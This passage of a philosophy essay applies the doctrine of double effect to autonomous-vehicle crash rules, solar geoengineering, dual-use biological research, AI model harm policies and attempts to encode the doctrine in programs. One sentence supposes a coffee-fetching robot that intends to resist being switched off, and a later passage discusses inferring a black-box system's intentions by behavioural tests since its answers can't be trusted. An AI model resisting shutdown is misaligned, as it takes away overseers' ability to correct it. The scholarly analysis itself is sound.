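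A programmer could write a rule that does aim at people. In an example from *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019), a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will kill them. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid. Keeling thinks the car may brake, so a rule of simply minimising harm must be wrong. He explains this by the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The doctrine supplies another reason, since accelerating saves the crowd only if the car hits the motorcyclist, although Quinn would count this as the less offensive, eliminative kind of agency.

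Other objectionable rules don't use harm as a means. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a program that minimises expected harm will steer towards him. His injury would be a side effect, but the rule would make careful riders less safe for being careful. We need something like Moschella's fairness test to condemn it.

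Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids doubt that we can learn much about such choices from trolley cases. The cases leave out most of what matters in real traffic and set aside who is responsible for the danger. In trolley cases, we also know what each option will lead to, whereas a programmer has only probabilities.

Keeling answers that a factor such as killing someone does not stop mattering because other factors matter too. Physicists learn about real gases from a law that is exactly true only of ideal ones, and trolley cases may similarly isolate one moral factor at a time. To deal with risk, he uses the standard theory of decision:

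value of an act = the sum, over every possible situation, of (probability of the situation × value of what the act would bring about in it).

Trolley cases help us assign values to the possible outcomes, and the car's sensors and software supply the probabilities. The values can depend on whether the car killed someone or let them die, as well as on the number of deaths.

This is a good reply to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant. But it assumes that we can settle how bad an outcome is and then multiply that by its probability. Someone who gives extra weight to deaths that are certain to happen will reject that step. An absolutist has no finite value to multiply. She still has to decide whether a car may take a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone as a means, and she can't settle that from cases with certain outcomes.

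### Bystanders and the German rules

If buyers could choose their cars' crash rules, each would have a reason to choose one that protected passengers first. But if everyone did this, everyone would be less safe than if all cars minimised total harm. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller therefore argue for one compulsory rule of minimising harm. Nobody knows whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian in a future crash, so this rule gives each person the best chance of surviving.

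Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, compare this argument with the philosopher John Harris's imaginary "survival lottery". In it, a computer picks healthy people at random, and doctors kill them and use their organs to save several patients each. The lottery would also improve everyone's chances, so improving everyone's chances can't be enough to justify a scheme. This seems right, but the comparison is less damaging to Gogoll and Müller than it looks. A defender of the doctrine can reject the lottery because it uses its victims' bodies, and still accept the crash rule because a car that swerves doesn't.

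Hübner and White argue for a further limit to protect people who are not involved in the crash. Drawing on Foot and Thomson, they claim that a pedestrian on the pavement has a stronger claim not to be hit than the people already in danger on the road have to be saved. This matches many people's sense that those outside traffic should not bear its dangers. It is less clear who counts as involved. A cyclist in the next lane is part of the traffic, but he creates far less danger than the car that might swerve into him.

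A German government ethics commission adopted a similar limit in 2017. It prohibited any distinction by age, sex or physical condition, and added that "it is also prohibited to offset victims against one another". But it also said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, as long as those who create the risks of traffic don't sacrifice people who are not involved. The members could not agree on how to explain this. One passage in their report contains much the same argument as Gogoll and Müller's, that a rule which lowers everybody's risk equally is in the interest even of those it later kills.

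The commission also cited a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about shooting down a hijacked airliner. It took from the judgment that sacrificing innocent people to save others reduces them to mere instruments. But the passengers' presence does not help the air force protect people on the ground. The doctrine would class their deaths as side effects, and might permit them if enough lives were at stake. So although the commission's language resembles Quinn's, its limit on sacrificing bystanders is stricter than the doctrine and would apply to the ordinary switch case.

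Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a car's accident-avoidance system must aim to avoid and reduce harm, must put human life above other interests, and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law doesn't specify whether the car may hit one person to avoid five. A 2022 decree added that manufacturers may not rank the safety of people outside the car below that of its passengers. A Mercedes representative had suggested in 2016 that its cars would put passengers first, but withdrew the remark after an outcry. The European Union's AI Act doesn't specify what manufacturers should do about unavoidable crashes either, according to Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*. He wants settings that minimise overall damage to become compulsory before cars that favour their passengers become the norm.

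Real choices will rarely look like the ones the commission debated. Suppose staying in lane gives a passenger a 50% chance of dying, and swerving gives a cyclist a 10% chance. Swerving prevents five expected deaths for every one it causes, so anyone who would throw the switch has some reason to accept it. But it is hard to say whether a one-in-ten risk amounts to "sacrificing" the cyclist, and until someone decides, a programmer can do little with a ban on sacrifice.

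### Fewer deaths, different deaths

Some design choices determine who dies even though no one faces a dilemma. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) refers in its title to the metal frames that some owners fit to the front of large vehicles. These frames protect the vehicle but make a collision worse for a pedestrian. A self-driving car's position in its lane can also protect some people while increasing the risk to others. Suppose a fleet normally drives close to the lorries on its left, and 40 passengers and 10 cyclists die each year. If the cars move a few centimetres to the right, 30 passengers and 14 cyclists die.

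The change cuts total deaths from 50 to 44, and the extra cyclists' deaths are side effects. Ten lives saved for four lost is a ratio of 2.5, so the change is proportionate if *k* for side effects is at most 2.5. But the cyclists get nothing from the change, and they weren't the ones endangering the passengers. If we follow Moschella, the programmers should ask whether they would accept the new position if they cycled to work.

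Engineers can also trade pedestrians' safety for a smoother ride. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. It also held back hard braking for one second after detecting a danger, to avoid braking for false alarms. Both decisions put more risk on people outside the car, though neither was a choice between lives.

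The main argument for self-driving cars is that they will save many more people than they kill, and the German commission thought that only a reduction in harm could justify licensing them. Evidence from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, supports the argument so far. Its researchers found that over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same places. Injury crashes were 92% rarer for pedestrians and 82% rarer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. None of these groups seems to have been put at greater risk to protect the others, which makes the argument much easier to accept than it would be with the imaginary fleet. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Americans die on the roads at a rate of only about 1.3 per 100 million miles.

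A safety measure can save lives overall and still kill people who would otherwise have lived. Early American airbags inflated hard enough to restrain a grown man without a seat belt. They saved thousands of lives, but they also killed nearly 300 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children who might otherwise have escaped serious injury. Manufacturers then made airbags gentler, and safety campaigns told parents to put children in the back seat. The lives saved justified fitting airbags, but they did not justify keeping the original design when a gentler one was possible.

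Umbrello's *What do Trollies Teach Us About Responsible Innovation?* suggests that engineers should use trolley cases mainly to identify the tragic choices they need to prevent. A car that slows down beside parked vans will less often have to choose between hitting a child and hitting an oncoming lorry. This extends the minimisation condition to earlier decisions, so the programmer must ask how the car came to have only two bad options as well as which one it should take.

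### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering, a proposed remedy for global warming, might itself cause disasters. The most widely discussed method is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would send a little sunlight back into space and cool the Earth. This could spare many people from deadly heat, but it could also change rainfall, so that some regions might suffer droughts they would have escaped in a warmer world. The philosopher David Morrow examined solar geoengineering in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?* (2014), using both the doctrine and the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

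The droughts would be side effects, since the particles would cool the planet just as well if the rain kept falling. But the victims would be easier to identify in advance than the Pinto's, because climate models might show which regions were likely to lose their rain. People there could not opt out, and they might be among those who had done least to cause the warming. It would be hard to justify the scheme to them by saying that it lowered everybody's risk.

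The distinction between doing and allowing seems to count more heavily against geoengineering, because a government that sprays particles causes the droughts, while one that refuses only lets the heatwaves happen. But if a country has burned coal and oil for two centuries, the heatwaves are also its doing, so it is more like Foot's tram driver than a passer-by. A country with tiny emissions would be closer to the passer-by, and on Foot's view would have less right to act.

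Kamm's principle could divide the harms differently. If cooling the planet is what makes people safe, and the cooling itself weakens the rains, the drought comes from their being safe, as the rockslide does in her turntable case. If the particles also damaged the ozone layer and caused fatal cancers, those deaths would come from the means alone and would be much harder to justify under Kamm's principle, though a farmer who lost his harvest to the drought might not care about the difference.

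Cutting emissions would be less harmful, and the minimisation condition requires governments to take that option seriously. Some governments might say they had to use particles because the cuts came too late. Anscombe's complaint about the invasion of Japan would apply to any government that had blocked the cuts. Her complaint wouldn't settle what to do for people already in danger from the heat, but it would strengthen the case for compensating the farmers and for giving them a say before spraying starts, because stopping later would be dangerous too. If governments suddenly stopped while greenhouse gases remained high, much of the warming the particles had hidden would return within a decade or two.

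## Who answers when others misuse research or technology?

In 2001 Australian scientists reported an experiment with an unwelcome result. Mice periodically overrun parts of Australia, and the team had modified mousepox, a virus of mice, hoping to make the animals infertile. By accident they produced a strain that killed every vaccinated mouse, according to *Dual-use decision making*, and 60% of the mice with genetic resistance. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the published result might help someone to make a smallpox virus that vaccines can't stop. (He would need some smallpox first, and officially only two laboratories in the world have any.)

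Miller and Selgelid (2007) use this experiment in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* to introduce dual use, the capacity of research or technology to serve harmful as well as good purposes. The mousepox article is dangerous only if someone chooses to misuse it, whereas the Pinto's fuel tank killed people who were using the car as Ford intended. The scientists neither share the misuser's aim nor know who he is.

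Export officials also use the term "dual use" for goods with both civilian and military uses, but a military use can be good and a civilian use bad. Miller and Selgelid point out that an army may study a disease to protect people from it, while a drug company could spread one to sell the cure.

### Is misuse a side effect?

The decision to publish looks like a case of double effect. The scientists had a good purpose and could foresee a possible bad effect, but that effect did not serve their purpose. By Duff's failure test, a terrorist's attack is very clearly unintended. Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, suggests using the doctrine to understand dual use, which would then cover anything that people intend for good but that has foreseeable bad consequences.

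Briggle thinks the doctrine's test of intention is easy to apply. Someone should stop a scientist who is trying to make a weapon, but whether a scientist who is trying to make a vaccine may proceed depends on proportionality. Briggle expects risk assessment to be of more practical help with that question than the doctrine. He cites the philosopher Stanley Rosen's remark that only abolishing science would make us safe from it, and that we would also have to destroy all children, since any of them might grow up to discover something dangerous. Nobody wants to do that to be safe, so we have to decide which risks are worth taking.

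Suzanne Uniacke, writing in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, denies that dual use is a standard instance of double effect. The driver in her example, whose brakes have failed, can see that his car will hit the pedestrian if he swerves, but a scientist who publishes knows only that misuse is possible and usually can't say how likely it is. Any misuse also happens later and through someone else's decision. Hähnel's *Conceptualizing dual use* (2024) adds that people in double effect cases have little time to think. Uniacke is right to set that difference aside, because doctors and military planners often have plenty of time.

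The proportionality condition gives more weight to a harm that is certain than to one that is only probable, but this is little help when nobody knows how probable the harm is. Misuse also raises a separate problem because it depends on another person's decision, and we don't normally hold people responsible for what others freely choose to do.

### Answering for someone else's act

Uniacke approaches this problem through cases in which a bad effect depends on another person:

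- A driver swerves, and his car hits a pedestrian only because someone jostles the pedestrian into its path.
- The Gestapo threaten to torture or kill a hostage unless you reveal where a Jewish family is hiding. You refuse, and they hurt him.
- You take a job as a bartender. However careful you are, you will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk, and he may kill somebody.

She thinks the doctrine can apply to all of these, since you foresee the harm and don't intend it. But your refusal doesn't help the Gestapo hurt the hostage, because they already have everything they need. The bartender does help, by supplying the drink, so he is the closest to the scientist, who also gives another person the means to do harm.

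From this Uniacke concludes that you are responsible for what another person does if two things are true when you act:

1. You can reasonably foresee that he will do it.
2. Your act gives him the means or the opportunity.

Uniacke uses "responsible" to mean that you must take his act into account when deciding what to do, and that others can ask you to justify your part in it. You may have a good justification, so being responsible doesn't always mean you acted wrongly. A shop that sells thousands of kitchen knives can foresee that somebody will stab someone with one, but it can easily justify selling them because its other customers need knives to cook. She doesn't claim that her conditions are the only grounds for responsibility, so she leaves open whether you have to answer for the hostage.

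The conditions apply differently to the mousepox team's two decisions, to run the experiment and to publish it. When the scientists began, they could hardly have foreseen a strain that defeated vaccines. When they decided to publish, they knew what they had made, but they could foresee only that somebody *might* misuse the result. Uniacke's first condition concerns what another person *will* do. Read strictly, it would excuse nearly every scientist, since few know of a particular terrorist who will misuse their work. It seems better to weigh a risk by the size and probability of the harm, as we do when a driver speeds past a school.

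Someone who meets both conditions has a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a stranger does. Uniacke reasons that our duty not to harm people extends to a strong but not absolute duty not to give others the means to harm them. If we do provide the means, we have a special responsibility to prevent the harm. A bartender who has served a man too many drinks should try to get his car keys, and has more reason to do so than the other customers do.

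For a scientist, this duty falls mostly before publication, because she has little control over an article afterwards. Miller and Selgelid recommend looking for an alternative to both full publication and silence. She could publish the finding but share the details needed to repeat the experiment only with people who have security clearance. This applies the minimisation condition, but it would prevent most honest scientists from checking her results.

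### Putting numbers on the risk

In another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, Thomas Douglas considers calculating whether a project is worth its risks. He imagines a flu project with a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 people, and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. Its expected value in lives is

0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500.

Doing nothing has a value of zero, so on this method the scientist should abandon the project, even though nobody on her team intends any harm. The result is easy to reverse, however. Each of the lower rows here changes one of Douglas's assumptions:

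| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas's figures | 2,500 | 5,000 | −2,500 |
| The chance of an attack is 2%, not 5% | 2,500 | 2,000 | +500 |
| Unintended deaths count for 40% of their number | 2,500 | 2,000 (weighted) | +500 |
| Without her, others would still give the vaccine a 20% chance and the attack 4% | 1,500 | 1,000 | +500 |

Any estimate of the chance of a terrorist attack is a guess, and hardly anybody could defend a figure of 5% over one of 2%. Miller and Selgelid break such estimates into parts. Biologists judge whether the research will produce something dangerous, security experts judge whether anyone would use it as a weapon, and public health experts judge how many people would die. But if each group could be wrong by a factor of three, multiplying their estimates could give a figure that is wrong by a factor of 27. The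 odds also shift as people respond to one another, for example when scientists develop a new vaccine or terrorists learn of a new security measure.

Douglas points out that someone else may make the discovery anyway, in which case the scientist adds only the difference between the gamble of making it and the gamble of leaving it to others. The older moralists allowed for this too when they considered how far a harm depended on the act. The point is legitimate, but in a race between laboratories every one of them can use it, since each may truthfully say that the others would have made the discovery.

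The 40% weighting follows a suggestion by Douglas, who thinks that people who reject consequentialism could still use the calculation if they weighted outcomes by whether the agent intended them, as well as by probability. One attraction is that they would have to say exactly how much intention matters. But a weight of 40% would let the scientist go ahead with a project that she expects to kill twice as many people as it saves. It sets *k* for side effects at 0.4 in the earlier inequality, and the doctrine doesn't require so low a figure. A defender can hold that intended harm is much harder to justify without making foreseen harm any easier to justify.

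Douglas also mentions two other reasons people might give for discounting the attack, that the scientist merely allows it and that the terrorist is the main wrongdoer. If the scientist discounted the deaths for each reason, they would count for almost nothing in her weighing of harms and benefits. Uniacke's argument counts against discounting them this way, because supplying the means is something the scientist does.

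Expected value also ignores how widely the possible results vary. Suppose a finding is as likely to do 100 units of good as 100 units of harm. Publishing it then has an expected value of zero, the same as not publishing, but a cautious person would prefer not to publish. Douglas accepts that objections like this may defeat the simple method, but he would still start from expected value and ask for a good argument before departing from it.

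He also allows that scientists need not do the calculations themselves. A committee of experts could do them, and individual scientists could follow a simple rule, such as pursuing their work unless it breaks a regulation. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, discusses a much bolder view, which he calls scientific isolationism. On that view, people may make scientific decisions without morally appraising how others are likely to use the knowledge. A scientist who relies on a committee isn't an isolationist, because she expects somebody to make the appraisal.

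### Looking past the researcher's intentions

Regulators can also pick out in advance the kinds of research that need a closer look. Miller and Selgelid adopt a list of seven "experiments of concern" from a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. The list includes work that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a disease spread more easily or help it to escape diagnosis. They add four more kinds, one of which is any experiment with smallpox. An experiment belongs on the list because of what it would produce or reveal, whatever the scientists intend, but being listed doesn't make it wrong. When researchers wanted to publish work on the 1918 flu virus in 2005, an American advisory board reviewed one of the papers and judged that the benefits far outweighed the risk of misuse.

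Intention matters again when governments study weapons in order to defend against them. Between 1997 and 2000 an American project built and tested a Soviet-type bomblet for spreading bacteria, reportedly filling it with stand-ins for the bacteria. Some government lawyers thought this lawful as long as the purpose wasn't offensive. Other officials replied that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". Miller and Selgelid regard research for offensive biological weapons as plainly wrong, so a great deal depends on the project's purpose. Outsiders can't see that purpose, but they can sometimes see quantities. The Biological Weapons Convention bans holding biological agents in amounts that peaceful purposes can't justify, and a large stockpile is evidence of another aim.

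Hähnel distinguishes three views of what makes something dual use. Determinists find the danger in the thing itself, as with nuclear material. Intentionalists find it in the aims of whoever has the thing. Social contextualists look at the relations between the people who make it, trade it and use it. Hähnel prefers this last view, in a form that keeps what is right in the other two. For example, an honest scientist may work for an institution with bad aims, a problem that neither a list of dangerous goods nor an inquiry into her intentions would reveal.

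He still wants to use the doctrine to assess what each person intends, but he thinks some risks are very hard to assess. He calls a risk higher-order when a technology helps people create other dangerous technologies. One of his examples is the large language model, an AI system that produces text, because nobody can list beforehand what people might build with its help. Uniacke's first condition is hard to apply here because the developers can't foresee any particular misuse but can be fairly sure that there will be some.

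In 2026 the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, argued that by focusing on researchers' intentions, we miss how risks arise. Knowledge moves between settings, and people combine and adapt it in ways its creators can't predict. For example, contact-tracing tools built to protect public health during the Covid pandemic raised fears of long-term surveillance. Williams-Jones would rather ask who is in a position to notice a risk, and whether they are able and willing to act on it.

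This is a fair criticism of any ethics review that stops once it finds that the researchers mean well, though not of the doctrine, which also requires proportionality. Contact tracing involves programmers, health officials and perhaps the police, none of whom controls the whole process. When many people share responsibility, nobody may take it, as happened in the meetings at General Motors. Uniacke's conditions are useful because we can apply them to each person separately. A funder who pays for a project and an editor who publishes it both supply some of the means of misuse, and each is responsible for what they could foresee, even though the other also contributed.

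### Direct and facilitated harm

Companies that offer AI models to the public have the bartender's problem on a much larger scale, because a model may answer the same question for thousands of strangers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. Anthropic considers harm that Claude does directly generally worse than harm that Claude facilitates but that occurs through someone else's free choice. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and considers the first more culpable even if both do wrong.

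The distinction between causing harm directly and facilitating it differs from the doctrine's distinction between intended and foreseen harm. A locksmith who teaches the class because he wants a particular house burgled intends the burglary but only facilitates it. A careless locksmith who floods a kitchen while fitting a lock does the damage directly without intending it. The distinction is also not quite the same as Foot's between harming people and failing to help them, since someone who teaches a burglar is doing something. Anthropic's rule is closest to the idea that another person's choice reduces our share of responsibility, which Uniacke accepts only within limits.

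Anthropic also lists considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm should have. Several, such as how severe and probable the harm is and how much difference Claude's help makes, match the Catholic textbook writers' standards for proportionality. Anthropic adds others, such as whether the person at risk has consented and whether someone deceived Claude into helping.

Claude usually can't check who is asking or why, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If someone asks how to whittle a knife, Claude should explain, but it should refuse if he says he wants the knife to kill his sister. His remark makes the harm foreseeable, so Uniacke's first condition clearly applies. If he lies about his purpose instead, Anthropic thinks at least part of the responsibility shifts to him.

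When information is very dangerous, the best policy may be to refuse everyone, even if almost nobody would misuse it. Suppose that one asker in a million would use an answer to kill 10,000 people, and could not do it otherwise. Each answer would then cause 0.01 deaths on average, the same as a one-in-a-hundred risk of killing somebody. Anthropic wants Claude never to help anyone make biological weapons, even though a particular person may well be asking for a good reason, such as vaccine research. Absolutists about the doctrine also have rules without exceptions, but theirs forbid *intending* certain harms, while Anthropic's forbids supplying the means, whatever anyone intends. As a result, honest researchers lose some help.

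Anthropic adds that Claude need not act as the last line of defence, because the company and the businesses that use the model have their own safeguards. This makes those safeguards a serious obligation. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so writing good rules for the model isn't enough to fulfil its own duty to prevent misuse. Anthropic provides the means whenever Claude answers, and it can foresee that some users will lie.

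## Can a machine follow the doctrine?

Anthropic gives Claude written guidance and relies on the model to apply it sensibly. Some computer scientists have tried a stricter approach, turning the doctrine into conditions that a program can check. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and listed only three that applied the doctrine. These attempts are also useful to philosophers, because a program can't use common sense to fill in a step that the doctrine's defenders have left vague.

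### The doctrine as a program

The best place to start is Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. They count an action as complying with the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

1. No rule forbids the action.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount, γ (gamma).
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
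5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that it did not have to act.

The first four conditions are close to Mangan's list, and the fifth comes from Khatchadourian. To check them, the program needs a list of statements describing the situation, a number for how good or bad each possible effect is, and a horizon, which is how far into the future the check extends. A theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from statements by fixed rules of logic, then tests each condition.

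For the first condition, the prover looks for a rule against the action. For the second, the program adds up the value of what the action changes, at each moment up to the horizon, and compares the total with γ. The third requires the agent to intend at least one good effect, and the action must still pass the second condition when good effects the agent doesn't intend are left out. (This is a little like Hurka's view that a war's accidental benefits don't count towards its proportionality.) The prover must also be unable to show that the agent intends any bad effect.

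The fourth condition needs a definition of a means. When a harm comes before a good result, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete every statement that mentions any person or thing involved in the harm. If the good result no longer follows from the remaining statements, they count the harm as a means to it.

The researchers tried this on the switch and footbridge cases, with two people in the trolley's path instead of five. Each death has a value of −1, and γ is 0.5. Turning the trolley saves two people and kills one, so it easily passes the second condition. The program works out the agent's intentions from its duties. Under a rule of the logic, an agent that knows its situation and believes it has a duty there intends to carry out that duty. The researchers gave the agent a duty to save the pair, so it intends to save them. It has no duty to kill the man on the side track, so it doesn't intend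 his death. If the man is removed from the scenario, the trolley still turns and the pair still survive, so his death is a side effect and the action is permissible.

Pushing the man off the footbridge gives the same results as the other case until the fourth condition. If we remove him from the simulation, there is nobody to push and the trolley kills the two people on the track. His death is therefore a means of saving them, and the program rejects the push. The simulations and proofs for both cases took about four seconds.

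Oddly, the push passes the condition about intention. On Bratman's account, someone who pushes a man to stop a trolley intends the trolley to hit him, but the program classifies his being hit as a means and not as something the agent intends. The fourth condition still rules out the push. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also say their version covers Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which lets an agent rely on a harm she doesn't intend. If we dropped the fourth condition to allow the loop case, the program would also allow the push, and Kamm would not.

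### What the deletion test gets wrong

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect". They point out that it becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. We can see how much this matters by applying the test by hand to other cases from the literature:

| Case | What we delete | Does the good result survive? | The harm counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
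| Switch | The man on the side track | Yes | A side effect |
| Footbridge | The man on the bridge | No | A means |
| Loop | The man on the loop | No | A means |
| Morphine that makes a patient drowsy | The patient | No, because nobody is left to feel relief | A means |
| Explorers who dynamite the man blocking the cave | The man | Yes, because the exit is clear | A side effect |

The morphine verdict is wrong, because the drug would still relieve the pain if it didn't cause drowsiness. The program will make the same mistake whenever one person gets both the benefit and the harm, so it would reject most medical treatments that have side effects. The cave verdict is wrong in the other direction. A person who is merely in the way always passes the deletion test, because his absence would suit the agent. Quinn thought removing someone as an obstacle was less bad than exploiting his presence,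 but he didn't think this made the death a side effect.

The test handles Bennett's terror bomber, who claims to need only that the civilians seem dead. If we delete the civilians, nobody is left to seem dead, so his plan fails however precisely he describes it. Because the test removes the victims rather than their deaths, it is closer to Quinn's idea of using people than to the idea of intending harm.

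### Who supplies the numbers?

The verdicts also depend on numbers that the programmers choose, such as the horizon, which is how far ahead the program looks. In the switch simulation, the trolley would reach the pair at moments 4 and 5 if it stayed on the main track, and would reach the man on the side track at about moment 6 if it were diverted. A program with a horizon of five moments would count two lives saved and nobody killed.

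The threshold γ is a fixed amount, so the proportionality condition becomes

benefit − harm > γ,

whereas the earlier inequality compared the benefit with a multiple of the harm. On the fixed version, killing 100 people to save 101 passes as easily as killing one to save two. Most defenders of the doctrine would want a much larger margin when a hundred people are going to die.

Somebody also has to decide which effects are harms. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him far more. They define harming someone, roughly, as causing an outcome that is worse for him than some default. The car harmed Bob if the default is that he gets home uninjured, but not if the default is the worse crash. They regard this flexibility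 as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether someone was harmed are often disagreeing about the default. They may be right, but a program can't apply the doctrine until someone has chosen the default.

The program has two larger gaps. It cannot handle uncertainty, so it could not compare the gates in the flood case. It also evaluates one action at a time, so it would permit turning the trolley even if the agent could apply the brakes instead. The fifth condition might have helped, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take it to mean that the action is unavoidable. But they left it out of the formal version because the program would have to compute what the agent would prefer in a different situation, which is hard.

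### Counterfactuals and the house that would not evacuate

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already built a system that tests for means by removing an event and leaving the people in place. It checks whether the five would still have been saved if the man had not been hit. In the switch case they would have been, so his death is a side effect, but in the footbridge case they would not, so it is a means. This test also corrects the mistakes in the table. The patient would still have had relief if she had stayed alert, and the explorers would not have got out if the man had stayed intact.

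The HERA project (for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") builds the same kind of question into a causal model, a set of statements about what causes what. HERA can apply several moral theories to one model, including the doctrine and some consequentialist rules. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe what happened when their group used a version of HERA to control an imaginary smart home.

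The house is on fire at night. The program can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. If the lights are on, people can see, and if they can see, they will leave and be safe. The researchers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Doing both has a total value of 9, so it looks like an easy decision. But the program would not evacuate the house. The lights had a negative value and were a means to getting people out, and the doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means. (The model also listed the lights as an intended effect of switching them on, which breaks the rule against intending anything bad.)

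The obvious reply is that the doctrine applies only to grave harms, so a programmer could set a minimum size for the harms that count. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to repair the model instead by treating the use of electricity as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on. People see because the lights are on, not because electricity is being used, so the cost of the electricity becomes a side effect.

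This is a reasonable description of a house, but it is also Bennett's move. If a programmer draws one arrow from the bombs to the civilians' seeming dead and another from the bombs to their being dead, the deaths become a side effect of terror bombing. If she draws a single chain in which the civilians seem dead because they are dead, the deaths are a means. The program calculates correctly from either diagram but can't help her choose between them, so the closeness problem becomes a question about how to draw the diagram. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes another HERA tool, which checks whether an action treats a *person* as a means. It might find that the bomber treats the civilians as means whichever diagram the programmer draws.

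For now, people have to draw the diagrams in advance. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the concern that a HERA agent can't revise its causal model when it learns something new. Dennis and Fisher add that having the people affected read and approve the rules isn't enough. Many readers would have approved the smart home's rules, since each looks sensible and the trouble appears only when a program combines them. They recommend also checking the system against specific situations where we know the right answer, such as a fire at night.

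### Working out what a machine intends

In HERA, the programmer lists the intended effects of each action. This doesn't work for a system that has learned its behaviour from data. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention that a computer could apply to an agent's beliefs and values, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revised it.

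Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to act. More exactly, an agent who does *a* intends outcome *o* if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that it was also sure to cause *o*. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still light it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

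This reverses Duff's failure test, and it gives the usual results for the bombers. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would have no reason to fly, but the tactical bomber would still have a factory to destroy. The test also counts means as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and, if someone tries to switch it off first, to resist.

Ward and colleagues refine the test in two ways. First, it handles agents with several reasons, none sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, but wouldn't give if she got only one of these benefits. So the test has to guarantee a set of outcomes together. It uses the smallest set that works, because otherwise the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, would count as intended. Second, the test follows the agent's own beliefs. If Louis is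 driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. Under the revised definition, an outcome no longer counts as intended if the agent didn't believe it could influence it, as was possible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

The revision doesn't solve the closeness problem. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects something it values. Whether the civilians' deaths lie on a path from the decision to something the agent values, or on a side branch, again depends on how the diagram is drawn.

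But the definition may help with systems whose workings we can't inspect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so the doctrine forbids its action and permits the other car's. They conclude that nobody can check whether a complete black box follows the doctrine. Asking the system wouldn't be enough, because we would have to trust its answer. Ward and colleagues suggest changing the environment and watching how the system adapts. If the road is clear apart from a dog on the verge, only the car that likes killing dogs will swerve towards it. This turns Bratman's mark about guiding effort into an experiment. The test works fully only for an agent that adapts in the best possible way to every change, because a clumsy car might fail to chase a dog that it was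 trying to hit.

The same test applies to a self-driving car that swerves into one pedestrian to avoid five people. If the pedestrian were certain to be hit anyway, the car would still have to swerve to miss the five, so it doesn't intend to hit him.

One might object that a car intends nothing, because it only reacts. Many learning systems are "model-free", meaning they have no internal picture of what will happen next. They learn by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation, and then in effect look the action up. Such a system has no plans, so on Bratman's account it is hard to see how it could have intentions. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, think it can. People act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. Duff's definition doesn't mention planning either. It requires only that someone wants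 a result, believes that an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

The comparison with habit is helpful but incomplete, because a driver who changes gear without thinking could still tell us why she did it, and could stop if she had a reason to. A table of rewarded actions probably does not contain a belief that an act will have a certain effect. Ashton and Franklin also make a practical argument, which seems stronger. Some laws, such as those against fraud and driving competitors out of business, define the wrong partly by what the offender intended. If we refuse to find intentions in software, nobody can enforce those laws against harm done by software. That is a good reason to adopt a working legal definition of intention, whatever we think about the minds of machines.

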